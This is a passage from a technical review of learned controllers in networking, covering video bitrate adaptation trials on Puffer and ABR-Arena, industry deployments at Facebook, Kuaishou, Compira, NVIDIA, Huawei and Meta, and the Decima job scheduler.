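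The comparison continued on Puffer, and *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) analysed almost 900 days of it. Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced stall time by about 4% compared with the February 2019 copy. But in some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the old one, and in others twice as much.

They suspected that the cause was how Fugu picked its training data. It drew a million examples at random, and most were alike because most sessions are alike, so the draw could miss the rare patterns that lead to stalls. Their alternative, Memento, keeps the same number of examples but selects them to cover as many different situations as possible. It groups the examples into batches, measures how similar the batches are, and discards mainly those that have many others like them. It retrains the predictor only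 when the collection covers enough new situations.

In a live test on Puffer over 292 days, Memento retrained the predictor seven times, four of them in the first eight days. Its streams spent 14% less time stalled than those using the February 2019 copy, and their picture quality was 0.14% lower. Some randomness in what Memento discards was important, because a variant that always discarded from the most crowded region kept odd examples that were only noise, and its picture quality fell by 4.4%.

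These results suggest that the choice of training examples matters more than their age, at least for this predictor and audience. They don't rule out a sudden failure, and Yan and colleagues warned that a viewer on an unfamiliar kind of network might one day send Fugu "into a tailspin" before anyone could retrain it.

### How much data a small difference needs

In the main trial, only 4% of streams had any stall. Stalls totaled 7.9 days out of 13.1 years of video. Connections slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of the stalls. Even two identical algorithms would therefore get different results until each had played a great deal of video.

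Yan and colleagues measured this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing new samples from the recorded streams to see how much the average changes. With about two and a half years of video per algorithm, the 95% margin of error on stall time was between 13% and 21% of the average. A 15% margin around BBA's 0.19% gives a range of about 0.16% to 0.22%, which includes Pensieve's 0.17%.

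The researchers calculated that reliably telling apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two stream-years, or two years' worth of video. With a single year of data per algorithm, even a 20% difference in stall time could be chance. As a rule, detecting a difference one third as large takes nine times as much data, so a 5% improvement would need around 18 stream-years. Earlier papers had reported gains of 3% to 25%, in simulations or in live tests lasting hours or days. Live tests that short could not have confirmed most of these gains.

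The same noise makes it hard to train a controller by reinforcement learning (RL) on live viewers, because chance hides the effect of a small change in its decisions. Puffer had about 60 viewers at a time, so it needed 12 days to collect two stream-years of data, and training requires a very large number of such comparisons. A large company can collect data much faster. Yan and colleagues understood that YouTube had more than 60 million streams running at any moment, which adds up to two stream-years in about a second. But even a large test may not give a clear result. A test at Facebook with 30 million streams found no change in stalls beyond the noise.

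### Was the trial fair to Pensieve?

Pensieve was at a disadvantage because it aimed for a high bitrate, while the trial measured SSIM. The two can differ considerably. A black screen takes very little data and looks perfect, whereas a fast-moving scene can take a lot of data and still look poor. Unlike the other four algorithms, Pensieve did not receive the SSIM of every available version. The team had asked Pensieve's developers for advice, trained six models and chosen the best, but could not make Pensieve work with SSIM. Judged by bitrate, it came second, behind BBA.

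Giving Pensieve that information might have helped, though the change is harder than it sounds. *Implementing BOLA-BASIC on Puffer* (Marx, Yan and Winstein, 2020) describes the same change to BOLA, a heuristic that many commercial players use. BOLA's formula accepts almost any measure of quality, but with SSIM it could risk a stall by picking a version twice as large for a gain of only 0.4 dB while the buffer was almost empty. BOLA's developers suggested three changes, which improved the results only slightly.

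Pensieve's original tests also focused on a single video, which is easier than live television, where the content constantly changes. Yan and colleagues thought Pensieve could still be useful for a service that plays similar recorded videos over familiar networks.

The results for every algorithm are limited to video sent from one server in a university data centre to viewers in the United States. Commercial services usually send video from servers close to the viewer. The player also doesn't work on iPhones or in the Safari browser, according to Stanford University, which still runs the site. Yan and colleagues did not know whether Fugu would work elsewhere without retraining, or how local its training data had to be.

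### Gelato and Plume

In 2020 the evidence favored using a learned predictor inside a classical planner, as Fugu does, over having a neural network make the whole decision. Gelato, which has a neural network make the whole decision, later did better than Fugu on Puffer, Fugu's own site. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (*Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, 2024) trained Gelato by RL in a simulator, as Pensieve's developers had done, and tested it on Puffer for more than a year.

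Gelato's reward uses SSIM with the same weights as Fugu's formula, so it does not have Pensieve's handicap. Its neural network receives the size and SSIM of every version of the next five chunks, recent download times, buffer levels and rewards, and a record of stalls over the last 30 chunks. It does not use the congestion-control statistics that Fugu uses. Patel and colleagues trained Gelato on 40,000 traces from Puffer sessions in April and May 2021.

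They also changed how often each trace appeared in training. Fewer than 6.5% of the Puffer traces were too slow for the highest-quality version of the video. A controller that trains on randomly chosen traces therefore trains mostly on connections where almost any choice works, and rarely on the ones where stalls happen. Rare traces also make training unstable, because one round of updates may include several of them and the next none.

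Plume, their method for correcting this, has three stages:

1. It describes each trace by statistics such as its average throughput and how much the throughput varies. It starts with 16 of these and removes those that help least in telling groups of traces apart.
2. It sorts the traces into groups with similar statistics. For the Puffer traces, it considered between 6 and 15 groups and picked the number that separated them best.
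3. It chooses traces for training so that rare groups appear more often.

In the simpler version of the third stage, Plume weights each trace by 1/f, where f is its group's share of all traces. Suppose 900 of 1,000 traces are fast and steady, 80 are fast but erratic, and 20 are slow. Uniform random selection would pick a slow trace 2% of the time. With Plume's weights, each group is picked a third of the time.

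A more elaborate version adjusts the weights during training. Ideally it would favor the groups where the controller is furthest from the best possible reward:

gap = expected (best possible reward − current reward)

Nobody knows the best possible reward, so a second neural network estimates the expected reward for each kind of trace. Plume gives extra weight to groups with low rewards. The two versions performed about equally in simulations with Puffer traces, and Patel and colleagues used the simpler one on live viewers. The elaborate version did better on artificial traces when the training mix was unusual or very different from the test mix.

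A common alternative in RL is to store past decisions and replay the ones from which the neural network can learn most. Patel and colleagues tried this, but it did not help, because replay can only reuse past decisions and few of those were made on slow connections. They got much better results by dividing the traces at an average of 0.98 Mbps and sampling equally from both halves.

From October 2022 to October 2023, the algorithms in the live comparison played 58.9 years of video to more than 280,000 people. Compared with three other algorithms, Gelato with Plume achieved:

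| Compared with | Reduction in stall time | Gain in picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| CausalSim (a version of BOLA tuned in a simulator) | 75% | 0.28 dB |
| Fugu (the February 2019 copy) | 78% | 0.12 dB |
| BBA | 81% | 0.15 dB |

Gelato was the first algorithm on Puffer with statistically significant improvements in both stalls and picture quality. These improvements were far larger than the margins of error in the 2019 trial. But Gelato's picture quality varied more than Fugu's (0.77 dB versus 0.53 dB).

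The copy of Fugu was more than three years old by then, but its age does not explain the result, because between March and October 2022 Gelato with Plume also outperformed the version of Fugu that Puffer retrained every day.

In UC Irvine's *A New Framework for Improved Video Streaming* (2025), Sagar Patel attributes many of RL's earlier difficulties with video to "a simple yet overlooked issue: data skew". The live results support this for stalls. Gelato stalled 45% less than CausalSim without Plume and 75% less with it, so adding Plume cut the remaining stall time by more than half. Picture quality improved by 0.27 dB without Plume, almost the same as with it, so that gain must have come from the rest of Gelato's design. In simulation, Plume also improved Pensieve, but not enough to match Gelato.

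Puffer's public results list two algorithms, Maguro and Unagi. Maguro is Gelato with Plume, and Unagi is Gelato trained on randomly chosen traces. They are two versions of one design, so their high rankings do not count as separate successes for RL.

Gelato, a controller trained entirely in a simulator, beat both BBA and Fugu on live viewers, so the retrained Pensieve's failure in 2020 did not reflect a general limit of RL. But Gelato's training traces came from the same site where it was later tested. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, Plume only changes how often the simulator replays each trace. It cannot make the simulator more realistic or add kinds of connection that nobody recorded.

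### ABR-Arena

*Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested the same algorithms outside Puffer. The team, at ETH Zurich, built ABR-Arena, a smaller system that researchers can install on rented servers around the world. They ran it in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai between February and June 2025. Through Mechanical Turk, they recruited 11,156 people from 93 countries, who watched for an average of 2 minutes and 45 seconds. The experiment cost about $500. As on Puffer, the server assigned an algorithm to each session at random.

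The researchers paid viewers to address a weakness they saw in Puffer. People whose video keeps freezing are likely to leave for good, so over time the audience may consist increasingly of people with good connections, an effect called survivorship bias. Paid viewers have less reason to leave when the video stalls. The researchers' evidence for this bias is that the February 2019 copy of Fugu, which was never retrained, stalled about half as much in February 2025 as it had six years earlier. Better home connections in the United States could also explain some of that drop.

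All four algorithms stalled more on ABR-Arena than on Puffer, and the two versions of Gelato worsened by far the most. Both had outperformed Fugu on Puffer in March 2025. On ABR-Arena, the version with Plume stalled nearly 3.8 times as much as Fugu, and the version without it more than 3.6 times as much. In São Paulo, the hardest location, both spent more than 3% of the time stalled. BBA, which came last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu, though its picture quality was lower.

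Gelato's stall time also varied about ten times as much between locations as Fugu's. The version with Plume did worse in Ohio than in Zurich, while the version without it did better, so a test in either place alone would have been misleading. Hoffman and colleagues attribute Fugu's steadiness to its combination of a learned predictor with a classical planner. Fugu still stalled 86% more in São Paulo than in Ohio.

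The experiment collected only 510 hours of video, or about three weeks, including 302 hours from Zurich and just 20 from Mumbai. Judging by the 2019 trial, that is enough to detect only very large differences. The gap between Gelato and Fugu is that large, but the rankings within a single city are much less certain.

ABR-Arena's short sessions may also have affected the result. People on Puffer stayed for about half an hour on average in 2019, so the first minute, when the buffer is still filling, counted for much less there than on ABR-Arena. Some of Gelato's extra stalls may come from how it handles the start of a session rather than from unfamiliar networks. Longer sessions in the same four cities would help separate the two explanations. For now, Gelato's advantage is well established only for Puffer's audience, and a service with viewers elsewhere would need its own trial before replacing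 BBA with Gelato.

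## What companies report from production networks

Several large companies have run such trials on their own users and published the results, often with far more data than Puffer's. But the company that runs a test usually also owns or sells the algorithm, chooses what to measure and decides whether to publish. Two platforms that tried to improve their own well-tuned video systems report overall gains of around 1%. A vendor that replaced standard algorithms at its customers' sites reports gains of 25% to 50%.

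### Facebook's ABRL

Facebook tested a learned ABR algorithm called ABRL on its website's video player. Mao and colleagues at Facebook and MIT developed ABRL, and two of them had also developed Pensieve. The team trained ABRL by RL in a simulator, on more than 100,000 traces from Facebook's viewers, and made three changes to the usual method.

A standard neural network has a fixed number of outputs, one for each bitrate, but some Facebook videos had only two versions and others had many. ABRL's network therefore judges one version at a time. It receives the predicted throughput, the buffer level and the size of the next chunk in that version, and outputs a priority score, q. Once every version has a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

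pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σ exp(qⱼ)

Replaying each trace many times to reduce the effect of luck raised the final reward by about 12% and roughly halved its variation during training.

Facebook's team also had to choose a reward. They wanted a higher bitrate and fewer stalls than the existing algorithm delivered, but had no fixed rule for trading one against the other. Five adjustable numbers in the reward set how much bitrate, stall time and the occurrence of a stall counted. Testing each combination of numbers meant training a new controller, so the team used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next combinations to try. After 64 random combinations and three rounds of this search, several combinations had produced controllers that beat the existing algorithm on both quality and stalls in simulation.

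Viewers never used the neural network itself. Engineers wanted a rule that they could check and maintain, and Mao and colleagues noticed that the network's decisions followed a nearly linear pattern. They fed it random combinations of throughput and buffer level, recorded the average bitrate it favored for each, and fitted a formula to the results:

target bitrate = a × predicted throughput + b × buffer level + c

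The player then requests the highest-bitrate version below the target. For example, if a = 0.7, b = 0.1 and c = 0, a forecast of 4 Mbps and a buffer of 5 seconds would give a target of 3.3 Mbps. An engineer can immediately see how a larger buffer or a lower forecast would change the target.

In simulation, video stalled 0.8% more on average with the formula than with the neural network, and picture quality was 0.6% lower. The gap in stalling was wider in bad sessions, reaching 8.9% at the 95th percentile of the stall rate. The team also tried training a linear formula directly by RL, but it did worse than Facebook's existing algorithm. The neural network was therefore useful for finding a good formula, even though the player could then run without it.

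Facebook compared the formula with its existing algorithm in a week-long A/B test with more than 30 million sessions. The formula raised average bitrate by 1.6%, reduced stalls by 0.4% and increased watch time by 0.2%. On connections slower than 0.5 Mbps, it raised bitrate by 5.9% and reduced stalls by 2.4%. Bitrate was clearly higher on every day of the test, and the average stall rate was similar or lower.

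Mao and colleagues called the gains modest. Most viewers were on well-connected computers, and ABRL used the same inputs as the algorithm it replaced. They wrote that, for a simple rule with fixed inputs, tuning the parameters directly with Bayesian optimization was currently more practical than using RL.

### LingXi

Kuaishou, a short-video platform with 400 million daily users, took roughly that approach. Its system, LingXi, adjusts a single parameter of an existing rule. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and how it performed. Kuaishou employs Zhou, supplied the test traffic and benefits when people watch longer.

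The existing rule, HYB, requests the highest version that satisfies:

chunk size / predicted throughput < β × buffer level

The left side is the expected download time. In the earlier example, the player has 5 seconds in its buffer, and the large chunk should take 2.75 seconds to download at 4 Mbps. HYB requests the large chunk if β is 0.9, which makes the limit 4.5 seconds, but requests a smaller one if β is 0.5, which lowers the limit to 2.5 seconds. Kuaishou had used fixed values of β, whereas LingXi sets β for each viewer.

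About 20% of the viewers whom Jia and colleagues studied tolerated hardly any stalling, while another 20% tolerated more than 5 seconds. LingXi uses a neural network to estimate how likely a viewer is to leave after a stall, based on recent playback and the viewer's response to earlier stalls. Once a viewer has had more than two stalls, a threshold the team chose, LingXi simulates further viewing with different values of β and picks the one with the fewest predicted exits. In four cases the paper describes in detail, β ranged from 0.4 for impatient viewers to 0.9 for patient ones.

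The predictor's accuracy was above 95% when the team trained it only on moments with stalls. When they trained it on all viewing, only about 20% of the exits it predicted happened, because viewers usually leave for reasons unrelated to the network.

Jia and colleagues decided against letting the predictor choose the versions. One evaluation takes hundreds of times as much computation as an ordinary ABR decision, and viewers' behavior is too uncertain for predictions of it to control playback directly. HYB still chooses the versions, so a bad prediction can make the player too cautious or too bold but can't cause a decision that HYB doesn't allow.

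The test lasted ten days and used 8% of Kuaishou's traffic. For the first five days, both groups used the old system, and their watch time differed by at most 0.06%. Kuaishou then turned LingXi on for one group. Compared with the first five days, that group's watch time rose by 0.146% relative to the other's, more than three times the standard error. Its stall time fell by 1.3% and its bitrate rose by 0.1%. On connections slower than 2 Mbps, stall time fell by up to 15%.

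Kuaishou's users watch for about two hours a day, so LingXi's 0.146% gain in watch time is about 11 seconds a day per person. The gain was largest on the first day, and five days is too short to know how much of it would last.

An earlier test at Kuaishou suggests why the overall gains are so small. The team compared the existing algorithm with two other versions, one tuned for higher quality and one for fewer stalls. Quality differed by about 0.5% and stall time by about 2%. The version tuned for fewer stalls clearly scored best under the QoE formula that Pensieve used, but no version consistently had the longest watch time. More than 90% of Kuaishou's users have no stalls on a given day, so most have little to gain from a better algorithm.

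### Compira Labs and PCC Vivace

In laboratory tests, PCC Vivace usually lost bandwidth to Cubic and adapted slowly to changing links. Compira Labs has nevertheless built a product around it for companies that deliver video, games and other data. Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild*, report on six years of using it. They all work for Compira, and one of them, Michael Schapira, helped develop Vivace.

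A Vivace sender scores each rate it tries with a utility function:

u(x) = αx^δ − βxL − γx(dRTT/dt)

Here x is the sending rate. The first term rewards speed, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each additional Mbps worth a little less than the one before. L is the fraction of packets lost, so xL is the amount of data lost per second, and β sets the penalty for it. The last term penalizes a growing queue. dRTT/dt is how fast the RTT is changing, which is positive while the queue grows, zero while its length is constant and negative while it drains. Raising β or γ makes the sender more cautious, and raising α or δ makes it more aggressive.

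A Vivace sender alone on a 20 Mbps link, with α = 1, δ = 0.9 and β = γ = 10, has a utility of 14.8 when it sends at 20 Mbps with no loss and no queue. At 22 Mbps, 2 megabits join the queue every second. The link takes 0.1 seconds to send them, so the RTT grows by 0.1 seconds per second. The reward for speed rises to 16.2, but the delay penalty is 10 × 22 × 0.1 = 22, so the utility falls to about −6. Once the queue is full, the RTT stops growing, but 2 of every 22 megabits are lost. The loss penalty is then 20, and the utility is about −4. Both utilities are lower than at 20 Mbps, so the sender slows down.

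Compira's system has two parts. A Vivace module on each server or in each car adjusts the sending rate within milliseconds, using only its own measurements. A tuner in the cloud adjusts Vivace's parameters every 10 to 20 minutes. It tunes them separately for each kind of service and for 8 to 20 groups of internet addresses per server, since mobile and home broadband networks may need different settings. If the cloud fails, the modules keep running with their last settings.

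The tuner also learns by trial and error. If θ is the current list of settings, it picks a random direction, v, and tries the nearby settings θ + φv, where φ is small. After 20 minutes or so, it calculates a reward, r, and updates θ:

θ ← θ + η · r · v

The constant η scales each step. Directions that earn higher rewards cause larger steps, so θ drifts towards better settings over many trials. The tuner averages several trials to reduce noise. It also keeps separate settings for three parts of the day, on weekdays and at weekends, and adjusts only the three or four parameters that currently matter most.

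Compira and its customer agree on the reward. For game downloads, Cohen and colleagues give a simple example:

r = T − 10L

The score is T − 10L, where T is the throughput in Mbps and L is the loss rate in percent, so 1 Mbps of extra throughput offsets 0.1 percentage points of extra loss. Downloads at 20 Mbps with 0.2% loss score 18. Settings that give 21 Mbps with 0.25% loss score 18.5, so the tuner would choose them. If the loss at 21 Mbps were 0.35%, the score would be 17.5, and the tuner would keep the original settings.

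Sometimes the metric a customer cares about arrives too late to train on. One of Compira's customers distributes videos for TikTok, which sent it quality scores only once a day. Compira worked out which of its own measurements best matched those scores, mainly throughput and median RTT, and trained on a combination of them. This works only while those measurements track what viewers experience, so someone has to keep comparing them with TikTok's scores.

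### Short videos on mobile networks

Vivace's developers had tested it mostly with long transfers on fast, fairly stable links. Compira's first version behaved erratically on real networks. Many of the problems came from short videos on mobile connections, where data is sent in brief bursts with long silences between them.

Vivace could be too slow to adjust its rate. It measures each rate for about two round trips and needs two to four measurements before it makes a change. With an RTT of 100 milliseconds, one change can take 0.8 seconds. A 600-kilobyte piece of video takes about half a second to download at 10 Mbps, so the transfer can end before the sender has adjusted once. Measurements were also unreliable when the server had little to send, because a handful of acknowledgements provide almost no information about the link. And when a mobile connection suddenly got much worse, Vivace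 could only lower its rate step by step.

Cohen and colleagues made several repairs:

- Each change of rate now also serves as a measurement, which makes decisions three to five times faster. If enough acknowledgements arrive early, the sender can slow down without waiting for the full two round trips, but it can't speed up early.
- The sender ignores measurements based on too few packets, takes longer ones on slow links and filters out isolated losses.
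- Emergency brakes cut the rate sharply if more than about 10% of packets are lost, if delay is extreme, or if data arrives much more slowly than the server sends it.
- The tuner can only choose settings within fixed bounds. For example, the penalty for loss has a minimum, partly to protect other people's traffic.
- If rewards stay below average, or loss and delay are unusually high, the system reverts to a safe configuration known to work acceptably in many places. Tuning then starts again from there.

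Compira's engineers chose these limits from experience and controlled experiments, while other researchers have used automated search to find similar guards. Vivace's developers had proved that its regret, the gap between what a sender achieved and the best it could have achieved, stays bounded, and that competing Vivace senders settle on a fair split. Because the repairs changed the algorithm, those proofs don't automatically cover the modified version.

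The tuner learned very different settings for two kinds of network, and no single fixed setting would have suited both. On Southeast Asian mobile networks, it made Vivace sensitive to delay but tolerant of loss, because phones there often lose packets for reasons other than congestion. In an emulated network where the provider throttled heavy traffic, it learned the reverse and made Vivace react strongly to loss, because such a connection works well until it reaches its allowance and then suddenly drops packets.

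### What Compira's customers gained

In each of these tests, some servers used Compira's system while others at the same site used a standard algorithm:

| Service | Compared with | Length | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, two Latin American countries | Cubic | One month | 36% and 31% less stall time |
| Game downloads, North America | BBR | Three weeks | Median download time more than halved |
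| Recorded video, Middle East | BBR | One month | Share of time stalled down by 32% |
| TikTok videos, Southeast Asia | BBR | Four weeks | Higher throughput and slightly lower RTT |

The test in cars was smaller and its results were mixed. A car manufacturer wanted shorter delays for data such as live video from a car's cameras. The team drove a car for five half-hour trips in an Asian country, continuously uploading files over a mobile network and switching between two algorithms every 30 seconds. Cohen and colleagues identify the comparison algorithm as Cubic in most of their account, but as BBR in one sentence. The tuner reduced median RTT from 228 to 70 milliseconds, but it also reduced average throughput by 5% and median throughput by 32%, from 1.94 to 1.31 megabytes per second. The reward strongly penalized delay, so this trade-off matched the manufacturer's request, but a customer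 who mainly wanted fast uploads would have been worse off.

These gains are far larger than those at Facebook and Kuaishou, for several possible reasons. Facebook and Kuaishou compared learning with algorithms that their own engineers had tuned for years, while Compira's customers had been using general-purpose ones. Many of Compira's tests also took place on poor networks, where Facebook and Kuaishou saw their largest gains too. Compira also has a commercial incentive to report large gains. The television and game tests compared one server with another, so a difference between the two machines could explain part of the result, although probably not a halving of download times.

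It's also unclear how much of the gain came from learning, because none of these tests compared the tuner with the modified Vivace at fixed, sensible settings, or with a version of BBR that an engineer had adjusted for the same network. The tests didn't measure the effect on other people's traffic either, so Cohen and colleagues rely on the bounds and earlier controlled experiments for that.

### Learned control inside data centres

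Machines in a data centre are close together, and their links are fast, often 100,000 Mbps. A round trip can take 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), so a sender has to react thousands of times faster than on the Internet.

NVIDIA, which sells network cards for data centres, developed an RL sender called RL-CC. Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* that it outperformed widely used heuristics in a simulator. In a blog post, *The Data Center's Traffic Cop*, NVIDIA claimed at least 1.5 times the throughput and a quarter of the delay of the best heuristic, but described a version fast enough for network hardware as "still a work in progress".

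The main obstacle was the small processor on the network card. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, set a limit of about 2 microseconds for each decision. Even after simplification, their neural network took 450 microseconds, and a version without memory took 17. So they recorded the trained network's decisions and fitted up to ten small decision trees to imitate them, with each new tree correcting the errors of the previous ones. A decision tree is a series of if-then tests, which a simple processor can run quickly, and the trees took 0.9 microseconds.

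In simulations that gave both versions the same reaction time, the trees performed as well as the neural network they imitated. On real network cards, with 128 transfers going to one machine, the neural network without memory used 39% of the link and lost about 16,000 packets per transfer, while the trees used 85% and lost about 7. The neural network's decisions were good but came too late, and the simulations could not show this because their reaction time was fixed.

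Fuhrer and colleagues then tested the trees on a cluster of 64 machines with artificial traffic. They compared the trees with DCQCN, a common heuristic, and with their own version of Swift, a heuristic from Google. When many machines sent to one, DCQCN had slightly higher throughput than RL-CC but much longer delays. When every machine sent to every other, RL-CC had higher throughput and shorter delays than DCQCN. The team could also see some of what RL-CC had learned. It cut its sending rate by about 10% when congestion began but by only 6% when congestion continued, apparently because other senders would be slowing down too.

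These results show that a learned sender can run on real hardware, but the cluster carried no customers' traffic. The authors called their work "an initial step" and wrote that no learning-based congestion control was then in production. NVIDIA's *Congestion Control Infrastructure* documentation now lists two ready-made algorithms, DCQCN and ZTR-RTT, but not RL-CC. ZTR-RTT adds RTT measurements to DCQCN's approach. Customers can load their own algorithms, so some may be using a learned one.

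Huawei took a less direct approach, which it reports did reach production. In many data centres, switches mark packets when a queue grows past a threshold, and senders slow down when they see the marks. The best threshold depends on the traffic. In tests described in *ACC* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 500 kilobytes worked best when 8 servers sent 32 transfers each to one machine, but 50 kilobytes worked best with 15 servers sending 8 transfers each. Operators often need weeks or months to choose such settings and then keep them fixed.

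ACC puts an RL program on each switch. The program measures queue length, throughput and the number of marked packets, and adjusts the thresholds for marking packets. Huawei first trained it on recorded traffic, then let it continue learning on the live network, where it tried random settings at first but quickly did so less often. The team had considered one central program for the whole network, but collecting data from all the switches took several milliseconds, far longer than a burst of traffic lasts.

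ACC works alongside the senders' own congestion control, so operators can keep their existing network cards and software. In a storage system with about 300 machines, Huawei measured up to 20% more storage operations per second than with well-tuned fixed thresholds, and transfers finished up to 30% sooner. Huawei sells data-centre networks and promoted ACC as one of its innovations in that business (Huawei, 2021).

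Learning had a limited role in most of the systems that carried real users' traffic. LingXi, Compira's tuner and ACC all adjust the settings of a rule that people wrote or that engineers can at least inspect, and Facebook turned its neural network into a short formula before using it. This reduces the harm a bad decision can do but also limits the possible gain.

### Meta's experience with DCTCP

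Some of the problems companies had with learned controllers arise with any new algorithm. *A large-scale deployment of DCTCP* (Dhamija, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta replaced Cubic inside its data centres with DCTCP, a human-designed algorithm. Most of its authors worked at Meta, which was improving its own network and had no algorithm to sell.

DCTCP slows down in proportion to the share of data that switches have marked. If they keep marking everything, it halves its window, and if they mark half of the data, it cuts the window by a quarter. When Meta began the project in 2018, DCTCP had been public for eight years and part of Linux for four. The engineers expected a smooth transition, but found problems almost everywhere:

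- DCTCP works only over short distances, so traffic between regions had to stay on Cubic, and the two shared the same queues. Cubic tends to fill a queue, while DCTCP tries to keep it short.
- A bug in older versions of Linux could stall a connection for 40 milliseconds.
- One vendor's network card held back small groups of packets for a millisecond. In a test with two transfers, one got 91% of the link and the other 2%.
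- Some switches rounded thresholds down. A setting of 120 kilobytes could take effect at 100.
- Many connections stayed open for days and could not change algorithm while running, so Meta had to move traffic out of whole regions to restart them.

The first regional rollout also caused database connections to time out, although the usual measurements showed less packet loss and better link use. The packets that confirm a new connection lacked the label that identifies DCTCP traffic, so switches applied Cubic's limits to them and dropped them when queues were long. The problem didn't show up in averages over all traffic because these packets are a tiny part of the total.

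Meta introduced DCTCP region by region over four months, and retransmissions fell by about 75%. To check the cause, engineers switched DCTCP off in one region for a few hours. Throughput there dropped by about 10%, and retransmissions rose to 4.5 times their previous level.

Incompatible hardware, mixed traffic during the transition and missing measurements would also have caused problems for a learned sender. Learning created other difficulties for the teams at Facebook, Compira and NVIDIA, which had to find a reward that matched what users wanted, make the controller fast enough and stop it from learning from meaningless measurements.

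Learned controllers may also make ordinary faults harder to find. When one of two transfers got 91% of the link, Meta's engineers saw that switches were marking both about equally often. Under DCTCP's rule, the two should then have converged, so the engineers looked elsewhere and found the fault in the network card. If a neural network had been in control, the uneven split could just as well have been learned behavior, like that of Orca and Sage in the laboratory. Dhamija and colleagues concluded that congestion control for large data centres should be simple, tolerate imperfect settings and have good fallbacks. Compira's safe configuration and Facebook's linear formula fit this advice better than a neural network that sets the rate directly.

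### The failures that nobody publishes

Company reports on learned controllers are subject to publication bias. A company that tries a controller and abandons it has little reason to publish, because writing a report takes time, may embarrass the company and could help competitors. Conferences also tend to prefer results that improve on earlier ones. If ten companies try a controller and only the two that succeed publish, readers see only the successes. Nobody knows how many attempts there have been in networking, so the published cases cannot show how often learned control works.

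Outsiders learn little when a project like RL-CC doesn't become a product. NVIDIA may have found problems in later tests, customers may not have wanted RL-CC, or engineers may still be working on it, and the product documentation doesn't indicate which.

Companies can also be selective about what they report from a successful project. Compira's system served TikTok videos in several countries, but Cohen and colleagues give detailed results for only one. They don't name the customers in their television, game and car tests, so other researchers can't repeat the measurements. Companies mostly publish negative results when these support a positive story. Kuaishou presented its finding that better QoE scores didn't lengthen watch time as the motivation for LingXi, and Facebook's failed attempt to directly train a linear formula helps to justify its neural network.

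The bias hardly weakens the evidence that Facebook's formula raised bitrates during the week of its test, because the comparison was randomized and very large. It matters much more for a company deciding whether to start a similar project, since the published gains come from projects that went well. The small gains at Facebook and Kuaishou are probably a better guide for an operator whose heuristics are already well tuned. An operator with many users on slow connections could reasonably hope for larger gains.

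## Job scheduling, and controllers written as code by language models

Facebook used a neural network to find a short formula and then ran only the formula, and job scheduling has taken a similar course. In 2018 researchers showed that a neural network could schedule jobs better than well-tuned heuristics, but the learned components that Microsoft and Google describe using in production mostly make predictions for a hand-written allocator. More recently, language models have begun to write scheduling rules as ordinary code.

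### Decima

A large data-processing job consists of stages, some of which need the output of others. A job that produces a sales report might read two tables in separate stages, combine them in another and add up the totals in a final stage. Each stage splits into tasks that can run in parallel on worker processes called executors. The scheduler decides which stage to run next and how many executors each job gets. Extra executors don't always help. On 100 GB of data, one benchmark query kept speeding up until it had 40 parallel tasks, while another gained little beyond 20.

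Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, trained a neural network called Decima to make both decisions. For each stage, it receives the number of tasks left, their average duration, the number of executors working on the stage, the number of free executors, and whether those executors already belong to the job. Decima is a graph neural network, which means that it passes information along the links between stages. It computes a list of numbers, e, for each stage v:

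e_v = g(Σ f(e_u)) + x_v

Here x_v contains the stage's own measurements, the sum covers the stages u that directly depend on v, and f and g are small neural networks. The calculation starts at the end of the job and works backwards, so e_v summarizes all the work that has to wait for v. Decima summarizes each job and the whole cluster in the same way. It reuses the same few networks for every stage, so it can handle jobs of any shape with only 12,736 parameters.

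Decima acts when a job arrives, or when a stage finishes or has no more tasks to hand out. It picks a stage and sets an upper limit on the number of executors for that stage's job, then repeats this until no executor is free or no stage is ready. After each action it receives the reward

r = −(time since the last action) × (number of unfinished jobs)

In the earlier example, three jobs need 10 minutes, 1 minute and 1 minute on one machine. If they run in that order, three jobs are unfinished for 10 minutes, two for 1 minute and one for 1 minute, so the penalties add up to 33. With the short jobs first, they add up to 15. Dividing these totals by three gives the average completion times from before, 11 and 5 minutes, so a smaller total penalty means shorter waits on average.

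The team trained Decima in a simulator and ended each run at a random moment, because with a fixed end it could learn to postpone large jobs until the run was over, when they no longer added to its penalty. On a real cluster, where jobs never stop arriving, those jobs would have waited indefinitely.

The team then connected Decima to Spark, a widely used data-processing system, on a cluster of 25 worker machines. In 100 tests, each with 20 benchmark queries arriving at once, Decima's average job completion time was 21% lower than that of the best heuristic. This heuristic gives each job a share of the executors proportional to T^α, where T is the job's total work. The team searched for the best α separately for each test, which gave the heuristic the benefit of hindsight. When 1,000 jobs arrived one after another, this was the only heuristic that could keep up, and Decima's average completion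 time was 29% lower. The advantage was greatest in busy periods, when Decima finished jobs about twice as fast.

Mao and colleagues also trained Decima on different arrival rates and tested every version on jobs arriving every 45 seconds on average:

| Scheduler | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| Best heuristic | 91.2 s |
| Decima, trained on one job every 45 seconds | 65.4 s |
| Decima, trained on one job every 75 seconds | 104.8 s |
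| Decima, trained on a mix of rates | 82.3 s |
| Decima, trained on a mix and given the current rate | 76.6 s |

Decima did worse than the heuristic when it was trained on a quieter cluster than the one it was tested on. Training on a mix of job arrival rates prevented this but gave up some of the gain, much as with Remy's wide-range tables in congestion control. The averages in these comparisons had a spread of between 23 and 38 seconds, so the smaller differences are less certain. Training with fewer jobs or executors mattered less. In a simulation with 150 jobs and 10,000 executors, Decima was about 7% slower when trained with a fifteenth of the jobs than when trained on the full workload, and about 3% slower when trained with a tenth of the executors.

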